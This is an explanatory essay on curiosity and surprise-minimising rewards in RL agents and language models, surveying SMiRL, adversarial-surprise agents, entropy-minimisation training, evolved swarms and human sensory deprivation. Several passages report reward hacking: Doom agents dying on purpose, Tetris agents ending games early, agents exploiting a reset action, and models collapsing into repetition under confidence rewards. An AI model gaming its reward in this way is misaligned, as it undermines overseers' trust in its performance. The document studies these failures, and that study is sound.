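In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) use curiosity to teach simulated robots to follow commands such as "push red cube". Each robot has wheels, a movable arm, a camera and touch sensors. It receives rewards for completing commands, for varying its movements and for observations that change its beliefs about the hidden state of its surroundings. This last reward, the curiosity reward, is a form of information gain rather than raw prediction error.

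In the main experiment, six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible commands. The robots trained on 60 of these, and the researchers tested them on the other 120. Ten robots with full curiosity completed an average of 85.1% of the untrained commands after 60,000 rounds of training. Robots without the curiosity reward completed 41% after the same amount of training and 80.8% after 120,000 rounds. Curiosity was not necessary for this level of performance, but it roughly halved the training needed.

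Part of the benefit may have come from how the researchers designed the robots' world. Whenever a robot achieved a goal, a simulated tutor named it, even if it was not the one in the command. Robots with full curiosity also sought information from the tutor, which gave them a reason to complete goals. Robots that were curious only about sight, touch and the position of their arm did better than those without curiosity but worse than those with full curiosity.

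Vocabulary size also mattered. When there were only 48 possible commands and the robots trained on a third of them, success on the untrained commands fell to 29%, even with full curiosity. A standard reinforcement learning agent did much worse than the curious robots in the main experiment, but it also lacked their predictive model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curiosity.

Kandemir and Çelikok showed that rewarding information about the current state can attract an agent to randomness, even when the agent knows how its environment works. None of the robot experiments included a noisy television, so they don't show whether the robots would get stuck in front of one.

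### Surprise as a bonus for language models

Noise would also be a problem for a language model that received a curiosity bonus during reinforcement learning. If the bonus depended only on surprise, it would favour gibberish over an unusual step in a proof. A language model gives a probability to each piece of text it might write next, so the surprise of its own answer is easy to calculate. A proof step of 20 words, each with a probability of 0.3, has a total surprise of 20 × −ln 0.3, or about 24. For 20 letters chosen at random from the alphabet, the total is 20 × ln 26, or about 65.

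Designers could give the bonus only when the final answer is correct, but then a promising attempt that failed would get none. They could also reward disagreement among several predictions of whether an answer will be correct. Gibberish would soon stop getting this bonus, because all the predictions would agree that it was wrong.

### Whether seeking error serves to minimise it

The designers of these agents chose to reward the policy for raising prediction error, while the model's training lowers it. A supporter of prediction-error minimisation could say that the agents seek error in order to reduce it, since the policy finds the experiences from which the model has most to learn. BYOL-Explore seems to fit this description well, because it uses the same error to train its model and reward its policy. But if the designers reversed the sign of the reward, the model would learn by the same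 rule and the policy would look for predictable surroundings, such as a dark room.

The experiments therefore show that error can drive exploration when an agent seeks it. They don't show that exploration follows from minimising error, or that brains reward themselves for error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the brain chemical acetylcholine signals how much irreducible uncertainty an animal expects.

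Mavor-Parker and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether acetylcholine signals reducible or irreducible uncertainty. A mouse moves along a virtual corridor with two reward zones. Responding in one zone sends the mouse to a fixed position, and responding in the other sends it to a random one. If acetylcholine signals irreducible uncertainty, it should stay high in the random zone however much experience the mouse has. If it signals reducible uncertainty, it should fall in both zones as the mouse learns. The team simulated both possibilities but did not test any animals. Even if acetylcholine stayed high in the random zone, this would show only that the brain tracks noise, not that it subtracts the noise from a reward for error.

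## Learning agents penalised for prediction error

A penalty for surprise suppresses exploration if an agent can keep its surroundings predictable by doing nothing. If the surroundings change even when it does nothing, the same penalty can teach it to dodge fireballs, keep its balance or play Tetris. Researchers have found both results in agents that learn in much the same way as curious agents, but are penalised for prediction error instead of rewarded for it.

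### How SMiRL works

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward agents for reaching familiar states. The name is short for surprise-minimising reinforcement learning. During each episode, such as a game of Tetris, the agent records the states it visits and fits a density to them, which is a simple probability distribution over states. After each action, its reward is the log probability of the new state under that density:

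reward = ln p(new state | states visited so far)

This is the negative of the new state's surprise. The agent then adds the state to its record, refits the density and acts again. It starts the next episode with an empty record.

In Tetris, falling pieces pile up on a board and the player clears them by completing rows. The researchers used a board four squares wide and ten high, and the density gave the proportion of the time that each square had been full. If a square has been full 10% of the time, it contributes ln 0.9, or −0.11, to the reward when it is empty and ln 0.1, or −2.30, when it is full. The reward is the sum over all 40 squares, so the agent does well if the board keeps looking the same.

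The policy receives the density as well as the current state, because the same board can be familiar in one game and new in another. Having the density also lets the agent plan to change what is familiar. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter. The inside is unfamiliar at first but soon becomes familiar, and it stays more stable than the weather outside.

SMiRL penalises unfamiliar states, which is slightly different from penalising errors in predicting what comes next. An agent that switched between two rooms at every step could predict each move perfectly. But each room would make up half its record, so its surprise would stay at about 0.69 per step until it settled in one of them. SMiRL therefore gives an agent a stronger reason to stay in a dark room than a penalty on prediction errors would.

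### Skills in a disruptive world

Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL in Tetris, in two Doom scenarios where monsters throw fireballs, and on a simulated two-legged robot. The robot had to avoid sliding off a cliff, stay on a treadmill moving backwards at one metre per second, or balance on a pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. The SMiRL agents received no reward for any of these tasks. The researchers compared them with agents trained on task rewards and with two kinds of curious agent, one using inverse-model features and the other random network distillation.

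In Tetris, the SMiRL agent stopped losing after 3,000 rounds of training and did as well as an agent trained to avoid losing. The curious agents made more and more new patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse. In Doom, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs. The SMiRL robot learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge of the cliff, while curious robots jumped off. These results are averages over six runs for the games and 12 for the robot.

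Useful skills appeared because doing nothing in these environments leads to surprise. Pieces keep falling in Tetris whatever the player does, and only a skilled player can keep the board nearly empty. To measure this, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states that different agents visited with the entropy for an agent acting at random:

| Game | Novelty-seeking agent minus random agent | SMiRL agent minus random agent |
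|---|---|---|
| Doom, Defend the Line | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 |
| Doom, Take Cover | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 |

In the first three games, random play already produces about as much variety as an agent can find by seeking it, so reducing variety takes effort, whereas in Berzerk increasing it does. In River Raid, the SMiRL agent met more variety than the random one, so the penalty did not reduce variety as intended.

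Berseth and colleagues chose their main test environments because these were disruptive, and they expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games. They argue that the real world is more like their environments than the usual games. Weather and predators make this plausible, but a person in a well-supplied dark room faces little of either.

### The same penalty in a quiet world

Even in the disruptive games, the researchers had to stop the agents from reducing prediction error by ending the game early. In Doom, agents learned to die as soon as possible because dying returned them to a familiar starting position, so the researchers made them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked their pieces into a single tower to end the game. The researchers made the episode continue on a fresh board after each loss, so that agents had to learn to clear rows.

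Dying took agents back to somewhere familiar, which is also why Burda and colleagues' curious agents had learned to avoid it. Neither kind of agent valued survival in itself. This matters for the free energy principle, which links low surprise to staying alive. An animal that dies does not return to a familiar place, but the experiment shows that an agent penalised for surprise avoids death only if death, or what follows it, is surprising under its model.

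When nothing disturbs an agent, penalising it for surprise makes it inactive, as critics predicted. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) put agents in a maze where nothing else moved. An agent penalised for surprise stood still, while one rewarded for surprise explored the maze and found the goal.

Quiet places can have the same effect in a noisy world. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, built sets of four rooms, some empty and some containing lights that changed colour at random. The SMiRL agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall. Facing a wall is especially easy because the agent only has to change what it sees, not the lights themselves.

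The outcome can also depend on details of the training, not just on the game and the penalty. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL scored higher than every other method they tried. They thought this was because avoiding surprise meant avoiding cars. But Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-minimising agent scored zero in the same game. The two teams used different learning algorithms.

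### An explorer and a controller in one agent

Fickinger and colleagues combine seeking and avoiding surprise by giving one agent two policies that take turns to act. The Control policy gets SMiRL's reward during its turn. The Explore policy gets the negative of Control's total reward, so it learns to leave the agent in situations that are surprising for Control. Control then learns to return the agent to predictable situations.

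This arrangement is meant to avoid the noisy TV problem. If each observation reveals which state the agent is in, the entropy of its observations has two parts:

entropy of observations = average noise within states + entropy of states visited

An agent that maximises the total will favour noisy states as well as variety. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the time it spends in each state will be proportional to eʰ, where h is the entropy of the noise there. Suppose the agent can move freely between ten rooms, nine of them silent and one with a television whose noise has an entropy of 5. It will spend 148 / (148 + 9), or about 94%, of its time with the television.

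Only surprise during Control's turn counts, so Explore gains little from the television if Control can walk away from it. To get more reward, Explore has to find situations that are hard for Control to escape. As Control gets better at escaping, Explore has to find harder ones.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that this leads to broad exploration if Control can always reach a dark room (a state with the least noise) in exactly the length of its turn. Every state is then within one turn of somewhere the agent visits. Having a dark room to return to makes this exploration possible. However, the guarantee is loose, because an agent that never left a dark room would satisfy it if every state were within one turn of that room.

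The experiments are better evidence that the agent explores. It visited all four rooms during training and visited more rooms per episode than SMiRL or random network distillation. The two policies also developed tactics in response to each other. Control learned to go to a dark room, Explore learned to go back to the flashing lights, and Control then learned to lock the door. Although it did not see the scores, the combined agent also did better than the other methods in three of four Atari games and in Doom.

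Hugessen and colleagues point out that training two opponents can be unstable. The agent also alternates between exploring and retreating on a fixed schedule, whether or not its surroundings require both.

### Choosing whether to seek or avoid surprise

Hugessen and colleagues' agent decides at the start of each episode whether to seek surprise or avoid it. It makes this choice with a multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly between options whose payoffs are unknown. After each episode, the bandit receives a score for how much difference the agent made to the entropy of the states it visited:

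feedback = |agent's entropy − random agent's entropy| / random agent's entropy

Suppose a random agent has an entropy of 10. If an agent that avoids surprise has an entropy of 9, the feedback is 0.1. If an agent that seeks surprise has an entropy of 13, the feedback is 0.3. A random agent can't respond to what happens, so a large difference from its entropy in either direction suggests that the other agent has some control.

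The bandit chooses the option with the higher value of

average feedback + √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of episodes so far and n is the number in which it chose that option. The experiments also multiplied the second term by a constant. Without the constant, suppose the agent has sought surprise in 15 episodes and avoided it in five, with average feedback of 0.3 and 0.1. The values are 0.75 and 0.87, so it tries avoiding surprise again. After 150 and 50 episodes with the same averages, they are 0.49 and 0.43, so it seeks surprise.

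The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze, where it found the goal, and to avoid surprise in Tetris, where it survived for the full 200 steps. On a large map with butterflies moving at random, it learned to catch more than half of them, because catching them made the map more predictable. On a small map, catching and avoiding butterflies changed the entropy by similar amounts, and the agent learned to seek surprise by leaving them alone.

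The agent was less successful in some games that the researchers had not designed around entropy. In a simplified version of Freeway, it did about as well as an agent trained on the score, but it did worse in Seaquest and Space Invaders. In those games, an agent playing for points had about the same entropy as a random one, so controlling entropy gave little guidance about how to play well.

The adaptive agent's success supports neither seeking nor avoiding surprise as a basic motive. The agent chooses between them based on how much it can change the entropy, a criterion the researchers had to add. This criterion resembles empowerment, which also rewards an agent's influence on what it observes.

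### Rewarding a language model for confidence

The nearest case in current language models is training that rewards a model for being confident in its own answers. The entropy of a model's probabilities for the next token, meaning the next word or part of a word, is low when one token is much more likely than the others. Several teams have used low entropy as the only reward:

reward = −average entropy of the next-token probabilities

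If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33. The reward doesn't depend on whether the favoured token is right.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models became more accurate with this reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 11% to 27% on problems from a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 15.6% when it was rewarded only for putting its answers in the right format. Its average accuracy on five sets of questions rose from 50.2% to 57.7%, compared with 52.8% for a model given random rewards.

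However, the researchers trained the models on the test questions, without the answers, for everything except a set of primary-school problems. On those problems, one of the six models improved from 38.1% to 49.2%, but the other five gained 1.1 percentage points or less, and three of those five did slightly better with the format reward. The evidence that confidence training carries over to new questions is therefore weaker than the headline results suggest.

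*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports large improvements from training on a single question with no answer supplied, and attributes them to better use of what the model had already learned. This makes sense, because one such question contains very little new information. This explanation also suggests a limit, since the training can't make a model confident in a correct answer it would never have produced.

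### When confidence rises and accuracy falls

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain how this kind of training amplifies a model's existing preferences. They analyse a related reward, which a model receives for giving the answer that is most common among its own attempts. If that answer has a probability of p, fully optimising the reward once changes this to

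p e^(1/β) / [p e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

where β sets how strongly training resists changes to the model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 0.4 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Actual training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction, whether the answer is right or wrong.

He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 cases, the model just became more confident in its original answer. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

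One study compared five rewards for confidence or agreement on about 17,000 problems. Accuracy rose at first and then fell with all five, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

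*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model trained for low entropy ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt. Its output had become predictable, much like the input of an agent that stays in a dark room. The paper proposes a different reward, self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from being equal, and reports better results.

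Self-certainty has since shown similar problems. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside two rewards for low entropy. Most models improved for about 20 steps, then declined until they did worse than before training. The early gains came mainly from following instructions better. The models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark points where reasoning could change direction. One family of models trained for mathematics, however, kept improving.

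Zhang and colleagues found little benefit for models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, although Prabhudesai and colleagues used only such models. The number of training problems may explain part of the disagreement. He and colleagues found that training on 512 or more problems led to collapse, but training on 128 or fewer did not. Prabhudesai and colleagues' competition sets had only 30 and 83 problems. But He and colleagues tested this with the reward for common answers, so the explanation is tentative.

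*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models' accuracy on a mathematics test fell to zero while their self-certainty rose. Comparing several answers to the same question produced more lasting gains. The comparison was made at several points between each answer's most certain and least certain tokens. An answer received a reward only if it was more certain than at least three-quarters of the others at enough of these points. One model's average accuracy on 12 tests rose from 24% to 39.2% by the end of training. The best version trained on average self-certainty reached 34.5%.

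He and colleagues say that collapse is eventually inevitable once confidence no longer tracks correctness. Their results show that collapse is common, but one model's reward was accurate more than 80% of the time throughout its run. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for low entropy to be a useful guide. The model must already give good solutions a reasonable probability, and its confidence must track correctness. Training can undermine the second condition because it raises confidence directly.

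These results concern a model's uncertainty about its own output, not its errors about the world. A model that confidently names Sydney as the capital of Australia gets a high reward, and nothing corrects it. In SMiRL, by contrast, the game determines which states follow the agent's actions. A robot rewarded for confidence in its own next move could earn that reward by always turning left, but it might still encounter something unexpected after each turn.

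### Why pretraining is not a dark room

Before any of this training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. This pretraining reduces the average surprise of the text, but surprise serves only as a loss. The model can't lower it by swapping a physics paper for a page of repeated letters, as an agent might lower its surprise by entering a dark room.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare language models with active inference agents. They conclude that language models fit the theory except in lacking a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the effects. They thought this loop might soon close, and that models could then develop a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world.

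Ordinary next-token training would not create this drive even if a model's writing became part of its later training data. Writing more predictably would then lower the model's later loss, but training only adjusts how the model predicts the text it is given. It doesn't reward the earlier writing for making that text easier to predict. If it did, the model would be in a similar position to a SMiRL agent and could benefit from making its surroundings more predictable.

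### What decides the outcome

An agent penalised for surprise stays where it is or leaves depending on how much surprise it would face by staying, how much it would face on the way to a less surprising place, and how far ahead it looks. Berseth and colleagues tested this in a haunted house environment, where enemies pursue the agent but can't enter a safe room. The doors leading to the room move between episodes, so searching for them is surprising at first.

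Suppose that staying with the enemies costs 2 units of surprise per step. Finding the safe room takes ten steps at 4 units each, and being in it costs 0.5 per step. Over T steps, the totals are

staying: 2T

searching: 40 + 0.5(T − 10) = 35 + 0.5T

An agent that looks 20 steps ahead should stay, because the total penalty is 40 for staying and 45 for searching. Over 30 steps the totals are 60 and 50, so an agent that looks that far ahead should search. If nothing disturbed the agent where it started, staying would incur no penalty, and searching would not be worthwhile however far ahead the agent looked.

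SMiRL's penalty for surprise gave the agent a reason to prefer the safe room, but with that penalty alone the agent did not explore enough to reach it. When Berseth and colleagues added a reward for visiting places the agent had rarely been, it learned to search for the doors and accept more surprise early on.

An agent learns little from a disruptive world if it can easily hide from the disruption. Fickinger and colleagues report that SMiRL agents did badly in several games because they hid from enemies. The butterflies led to more skilful behaviour because the agent had to catch them to make its surroundings predictable. The agent's view also matters, since an agent that sees the whole map can't shut out the butterflies by facing a wall.

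It also matters whether the agent's model of what is normal stays fixed. SMiRL learns its density from the states the agent has visited, so an agent that starts in a dark room soon treats darkness as normal. Berseth and colleagues also initialised the density with a user-chosen picture of a Tetris board, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its pieces to resemble it. The picture worked like a prior preference, and Friston's reply to the dark room objection relies on such preferences.

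Other rewards can also outweigh the penalty. When Berseth and colleagues combined it with a reward for walking, the robot learned faster and fell less often. They used

total reward = task reward + α × SMiRL reward

where α sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose an agent in a quiet room could get food worth 1 by making a trip that adds 2 units of surprise. If α is 1, it stays in the room and goes without food. If α is 0.25, the trip costs only 0.5 and the agent goes. Berseth and colleagues chose α so that the two rewards would be of similar size.

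## Whether evolution would build in a penalty on prediction error

Berseth and colleagues chose how heavily to penalise their agents for surprise, but no designer made that choice for animals. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nature does not define a reward function for living things, so evolution must have produced some inborn preferences. If animals find prediction error unpleasant in itself, that dislike probably helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

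### Fitness, reward and learning

Prediction error could count against an animal in its fitness, in its inherited reward or in its learning rule.

Fitness is an animal's success at leaving offspring, and prediction errors reduce it only through their consequences. A gull that often misjudges the wind but raises three chicks is fitter than one that is never wrong and raises two. The free energy principle starts from a fact about fitness, that organisms survive only within a narrow range of states.

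An inherited reward is a signal, such as a sweet taste or pain, that an animal is born with and that teaches it what to seek or avoid. In a simple case it might be

reward = food + w × prediction error

The animal avoids error if w is negative, seeks it if w is positive, and cares only about food if w is zero.

Whether evolution would make prediction error aversive is a question about the value of w. A learning rule can improve an animal's predictions whatever that value is, as one did for Burda and colleagues' curious agents, so evidence that brains learn from prediction error is not evidence that animals dislike it.

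### The argument against an inherited penalty

An animal with a negative w would avoid unfamiliar valleys and foods because it couldn't predict them, so it would find less food and learn less about its surroundings than its rivals. Engineers' experience supports this argument. Rewarding prediction error often helped agents find rare rewards, whereas an agent penalised for surprise stood still in a quiet maze.

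A supporter of the penalty can reply that the animal would still want to learn which places are quiet. But once it had found a quiet burrow with food nearby, it would have little reason to find out what grows across the river. If the food then ran out, it would know less than a curious rival about where to go.

The supporter could also add a separate drive for curiosity, but it would have to outweigh the penalty for the animal to cross the river. Without the penalty, a much weaker drive would be enough. Weakening the penalty seems simpler than building a stronger drive to cancel it. This isn't decisive, because bodies do contain opposing mechanisms, such as the hormones that raise and lower blood sugar.

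Animals' fondness for routine is weak evidence of a built-in penalty on prediction error. A fox that has learned where the rabbits are will return to the same field every night, so its nights will become predictable even if it cares only about rabbits. Almost any agent that knows its surroundings well will seem to seek predictability, whatever its goals.

### The case for some penalty

Exploring can also kill an animal. AIhub's *emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (2020), an article about SMiRL, argues that novelty is plentiful in nature and that the hard part is keeping the body in balance, protecting a home, and avoiding hunger and predators.

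This weakens the evidence from video games, where curious agents could try again after dying. An animal can't, so a reward for prediction error that works well in Montezuma's Revenge might be disastrous for a mouse. A young mouse that can't yet tell which unfamiliar things are dangerous may do best to be wary of all of them.

A penalty on prediction error would also apply to harmless surprises, such as finding extra berries on a familiar bush. More specific penalties, such as pain and hunger, avoid this problem. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes theories in which reward comes from the feedback that keeps essential bodily variables within safe limits, and evolution sets the target levels.

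Supporters of predictive processing would call such a target an inherited expectation, and the gap between it and the body's actual state a prediction error. But accuracy alone would not lead selection to favour a target. If animals with a strong appetite for sugar leave more offspring, selection will favour that appetite even if they nearly always get less sugar than they want.

There is good reason to expect evolution to produce wariness, because unfamiliar places can be dangerous, and pain and hunger, because the body can survive only within narrow limits. Neither is a good reason to expect a penalty on every prediction error. An animal could fear strange smells and dislike being cold while still enjoying a new kind of puzzle.

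### Swarms evolved to predict

Some researchers have evolved simulated robots by selecting for accurate prediction, so the fitness measure penalises prediction error. Hamann's *Evolving Prediction Machines* (2014), motivated by the free energy principle, describes 20 agents moving round a ring. Each agent has four sensors, each of which detects whether any other agent is in a particular nearby stretch of the ring. At every step an agent either keeps its direction or reverses. It can't stop, but it can stay roughly where it is by reversing repeatedly.

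Two small neural networks control each agent. The action network chooses the next move, and the prediction network predicts what the four sensors will detect at the next step. A single genome contains the connection weights for both. Hamann started with 50 random genomes and tested each by giving it to every agent in a swarm. Fitness was the average number of sensors an agent predicted correctly per step, so the highest possible score was 4. Genomes with higher fitness left more copies, with occasional mutations, and he repeated this for 30 generations.

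The agents were not rewarded directly for how they moved, but their movements affected how predictable their sensor readings were. Kaiser and Hamann's *Engineered Self-Organization for Resilient Robot Self-Assembly with Minimal Surprise* (2019) explains, for a later version, that a pair of networks can score highly only if the robot's actions lead to the readings it predicts. For example, a network that always predicts empty surroundings scores well when paired with an action network that spreads the swarm out, but badly with one that gathers it together. Movements and predictions therefore evolve to fit each other.

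Hamann found four collective behaviours. In the first, the agents spread out and stayed in place. In the second, they gathered in clusters and stayed there. In the third, they moved together as a flock, so each agent's neighbours remained in view. In the fourth, they kept going in the same direction and ignored each other.

He ran the whole process 200 times for each of ten ring lengths. The median best score was 3.68 on the most crowded ring, where the sensors nearly always detected someone, and 3.64 on the emptiest, where they rarely did. It fell to 3.33, or about 83% of readings, on a ring of medium length, where readings changed more often. Agents on the emptiest ring were in something close to a dark room, because they could predict most of their readings by expecting to meet nobody.

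This pattern continued in later work. *Evolving Dynamic Collective Behaviors by Minimizing Surprise* (2023) reports that every behaviour the method had produced until then was static or repetitive, with mostly constant sensor readings.

Researchers have tried several ways of getting more varied behaviour. *Evolving Collective Behaviors With Diverse But Predictable Sensor States* (2015) argues that the pursuit of accurate prediction "needs to be complemented by a force that implements curiosity and exploration". Its fitness measure adds up an agent's accuracy in each combination of sensor readings it meets:

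fitness = Σ (correct predictions in a state / visits to that state)

Four sensors give 16 possible combinations. An agent that only sees empty surroundings, and always predicts them, scores 1. An agent that meets five combinations and predicts correctly 80% of the time in each scores 4, although it makes more mistakes. This measure produced a wider range of behaviours than rewarding accuracy alone, but the behaviours were still far from evenly spread over the range of possibilities.

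Another method is to fix what the robots expect. In *Self-Organized Construction by Minimal Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann (2024) simulated robots that push blocks around a grid. In one variant the predictions evolved freely, and in the other the researchers specified the surroundings the robots should expect. In both, the robots arranged the blocks so that their world became more predictable. The fixed expectations worked as goals, but the researchers supplied them.

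The 2023 experiments produced the first behaviours that varied with what the robots sensed. They added rewards for curiosity or for returning home, but also changed the robots' abilities and surroundings, so these preliminary results don't show how much curiosity contributed.

In all these experiments, fitness depended on accurate prediction, so they show what selection for accuracy tends to produce, but not whether natural selection would give animals a dislike of error. The resulting behaviours can still be useful, as the block-pushing robots show. But when fitness depended only on accuracy, selection mostly produced swarms that kept their readings constant.

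### The best reward for a learner

A more direct approach is to keep fitness fixed and search for the inherited reward that does most to increase it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, introduced a framework for doing this. The designer chooses a measure of fitness and a set of environments. Agents then spend their lifetimes learning from a candidate reward, and the best reward is the one whose agents have the highest average fitness:

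best reward = the r that maximises average fitness(agent that learns from r)

Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward by trying every combination of values for its parameters. According to *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), they found that the best reward could differ from the one the fitness measure would suggest and still be an advantage.

Suppose an animal can eat berries, which add 0.2 to its fitness at every step, or crack nuts. Cracking a nut adds 1, but the animal first has to spend a step finding a stone, which breaks when used. Nuts therefore add an average of 0.5 per step. An animal that learns only from the immediate effect on its fitness will keep eating berries, because finding a stone adds nothing. If it inherits a reward of 0.3 for finding stones, it will pick one up and then crack a nut. But if the reward for stones is 1.5,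 it will collect stones until it starves.

An animal that could plan two steps ahead would not need the extra reward. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) similarly argues that learners with limited reasoning may do better at a task if they pursue something other than the task's own reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) summarises Singh and colleagues as concluding that the best reward depends on the learner's properties and on what its possible environments have in common.

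On this view, curiosity is one useful reward among many. An animal might inherit a reward for novelty, as it inherits a taste for sugar, because both helped its ancestors. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports that Singh and colleagues saw the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards as one of degree. The framework does not fix the sign of w, so in a dangerous enough environment the same search could favour a penalty on unfamiliar places.

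In 2010, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* replaced exhaustive search with a method that repeatedly varies and selects computer programs. It also found rewards that helped agents learn better than the task's own reward did. Searches of this kind should help most when agents face many different environments, when an environment changes, or when agents have short lives, and all three conditions often apply to animals.

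### Searching over curiosity programs

Singh and colleagues varied the values in a reward, whereas Alet and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched over whole programs that calculate one. Each program uses the agent's experience to calculate a reward at every step. This reward can supplement or replace the task reward, and the agent learns from it by ordinary reinforcement learning. They use an outer search, which they compare to evolution, to find the program that gives agents the highest total task reward over their lifetimes, or the best performance in their last few trials.

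The programs combine ready-made parts, including neural networks, memory stores and groups of models. Trying every combination would take too long, so Alet and colleagues used each program's structure to predict how well it would perform and tested the most promising ones early.

*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, says that a search of this design found programs similar to novelty search, a method that favours behaviour unlike what came before, and that these programs worked in a much broader range of environments. This is better evidence for the evolutionary argument than the success of hand-designed curiosity, because the search kept these programs for the task reward they led to. But the search's designers were looking for curiosity programs and chose the parts accordingly, so it was not a neutral test of curiosity against caution.

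More recent searches use language models to write the programs. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* describes one in which a language model wrote the code for rewards and an evolutionary search improved it. The resulting rewards did better than ones written by experts on most of the tasks.

Agents can also exploit an intrinsic reward in ways its designers did not intend. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* follows an earlier study by the same researchers, in which agents used a reset action to exploit a reward based on satiation. People's taste for sugar has a similar weakness in a supermarket. Evolved motives can therefore mislead an animal in new surroundings, even if they served its ancestors well.

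Evolution may also have combined motives. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* argues that each intrinsic reward typically fails in certain ways, and that some could offset one another's weaknesses. For example, a penalty on surprise could keep a curious animal away from endless noise, and curiosity could lead a cautious animal to leave its burrow.

### What the experimenter decides

In these searches, someone has to choose the environments, the measure of fitness and the length of a life. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) defines a lifetime as lasting until the end of training, which the agent's designer sets. Fitness is then the total task reward over that period:

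lifetime return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the task reward after the first step, and γ, which is usually slightly below one, reduces the weight of later rewards. Shortening the agent's lifetime or lowering γ makes knowledge less valuable, because the agent has less time to use it or the rewards from using it count for less.

A simple calculation shows how much these choices matter. Suppose an animal has T days to live and gets 1 unit of food a day at home. If it spends ten days exploring, it eats nothing during that time and has a 10% chance of dying. If it survives, it has a 50% chance of finding a place with 2 units a day, and otherwise it goes home. Its expected food is

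staying: T

exploring: 0.9 × 1.5 × (T − 10) = 1.35(T − 10)

With 30 days to live, the animal should expect 30 units from staying and 27 from exploring. With 100 days, it should expect 100 units from staying and 121.5 from exploring. Exploring is better whenever it has more than about 39 days. If exploring carries a 40% chance of death, its expected return becomes 0.9(T − 10), where T is the number of days left, and exploring is never worthwhile. An experimenter could therefore make either curiosity or caution evolve by changing one number, such as the time left to live or the risk of death.

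Simulations can still show that a particular reward is enough to produce a behaviour, and under what conditions curiosity is beneficial. To apply the results to a species, biologists would need data from outside the simulations on how long its members live, how dangerous their surroundings are and how often exploring leads to something better.

The calculation also suggests that evolution need not have fixed a single value of w, because the same animal should explore when it has 100 days left and stay at home when it has 30. An inherited reward that depended on age, hunger and the presence of predators could make error attractive to a young, well-fed animal in a safe place and unpleasant to the same animal when it is old or in danger.

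## What people and animals seek: predictability, novelty or learning

Evolution could have made prediction error attractive, unpleasant or neutral, depending on how an animal lives. Experimenters can investigate which is true of people by letting them choose between situations that differ in how predictable they are and how much people can learn from them.

### What each view predicts

The views disagree most about what people will do in an empty room, in front of endless noise, and with a game they can learn:

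| What people seek | Empty room | Endless noise | Learnable game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low error | Stay | Avoid it | Prefer it once they have mastered it |
| High error | Leave | Keep watching | Lose interest as they improve |
| Falling error | Leave | Lose interest | Practise until they stop improving |
| Useful information | Leave | Lose interest | Practise until there is little left to learn |
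| Novelty | Leave | Keep watching until all of it is familiar | Lose interest once they have seen it all |

Novelty here means how rarely someone has encountered something before, whether or not they expected it. A stranger who arrives for an appointment is novel even though the visit was expected, while an old friend who turns up unannounced is surprising but familiar.

The views that people seek error, novelty, progress or information all predict that they will leave an empty room, so the room tests only the view that people seek low error. Noise separates people who seek error or novelty from people who seek progress or information. Progress and information are the hardest to tell apart, but a beginner who has not started to improve would give up if they were tracking progress and carry on if they expected to learn.

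### People in near-empty rooms

The best-known experiments on near-empty rooms took place at McGill University in Montreal. Bexton, Heron and Scott, who reported their results in *Effects of decreased variation in the sensory environment* (1954), paid 22 male students to lie on a comfortable bed in a small, lit cubicle for as long as they were willing to stay. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, gloves and cardboard cuffs limited the students' sense of touch, and a steady hum masked other sounds. They had breaks for meals and the toilet. Although the pay was generous, most left within two or three days.

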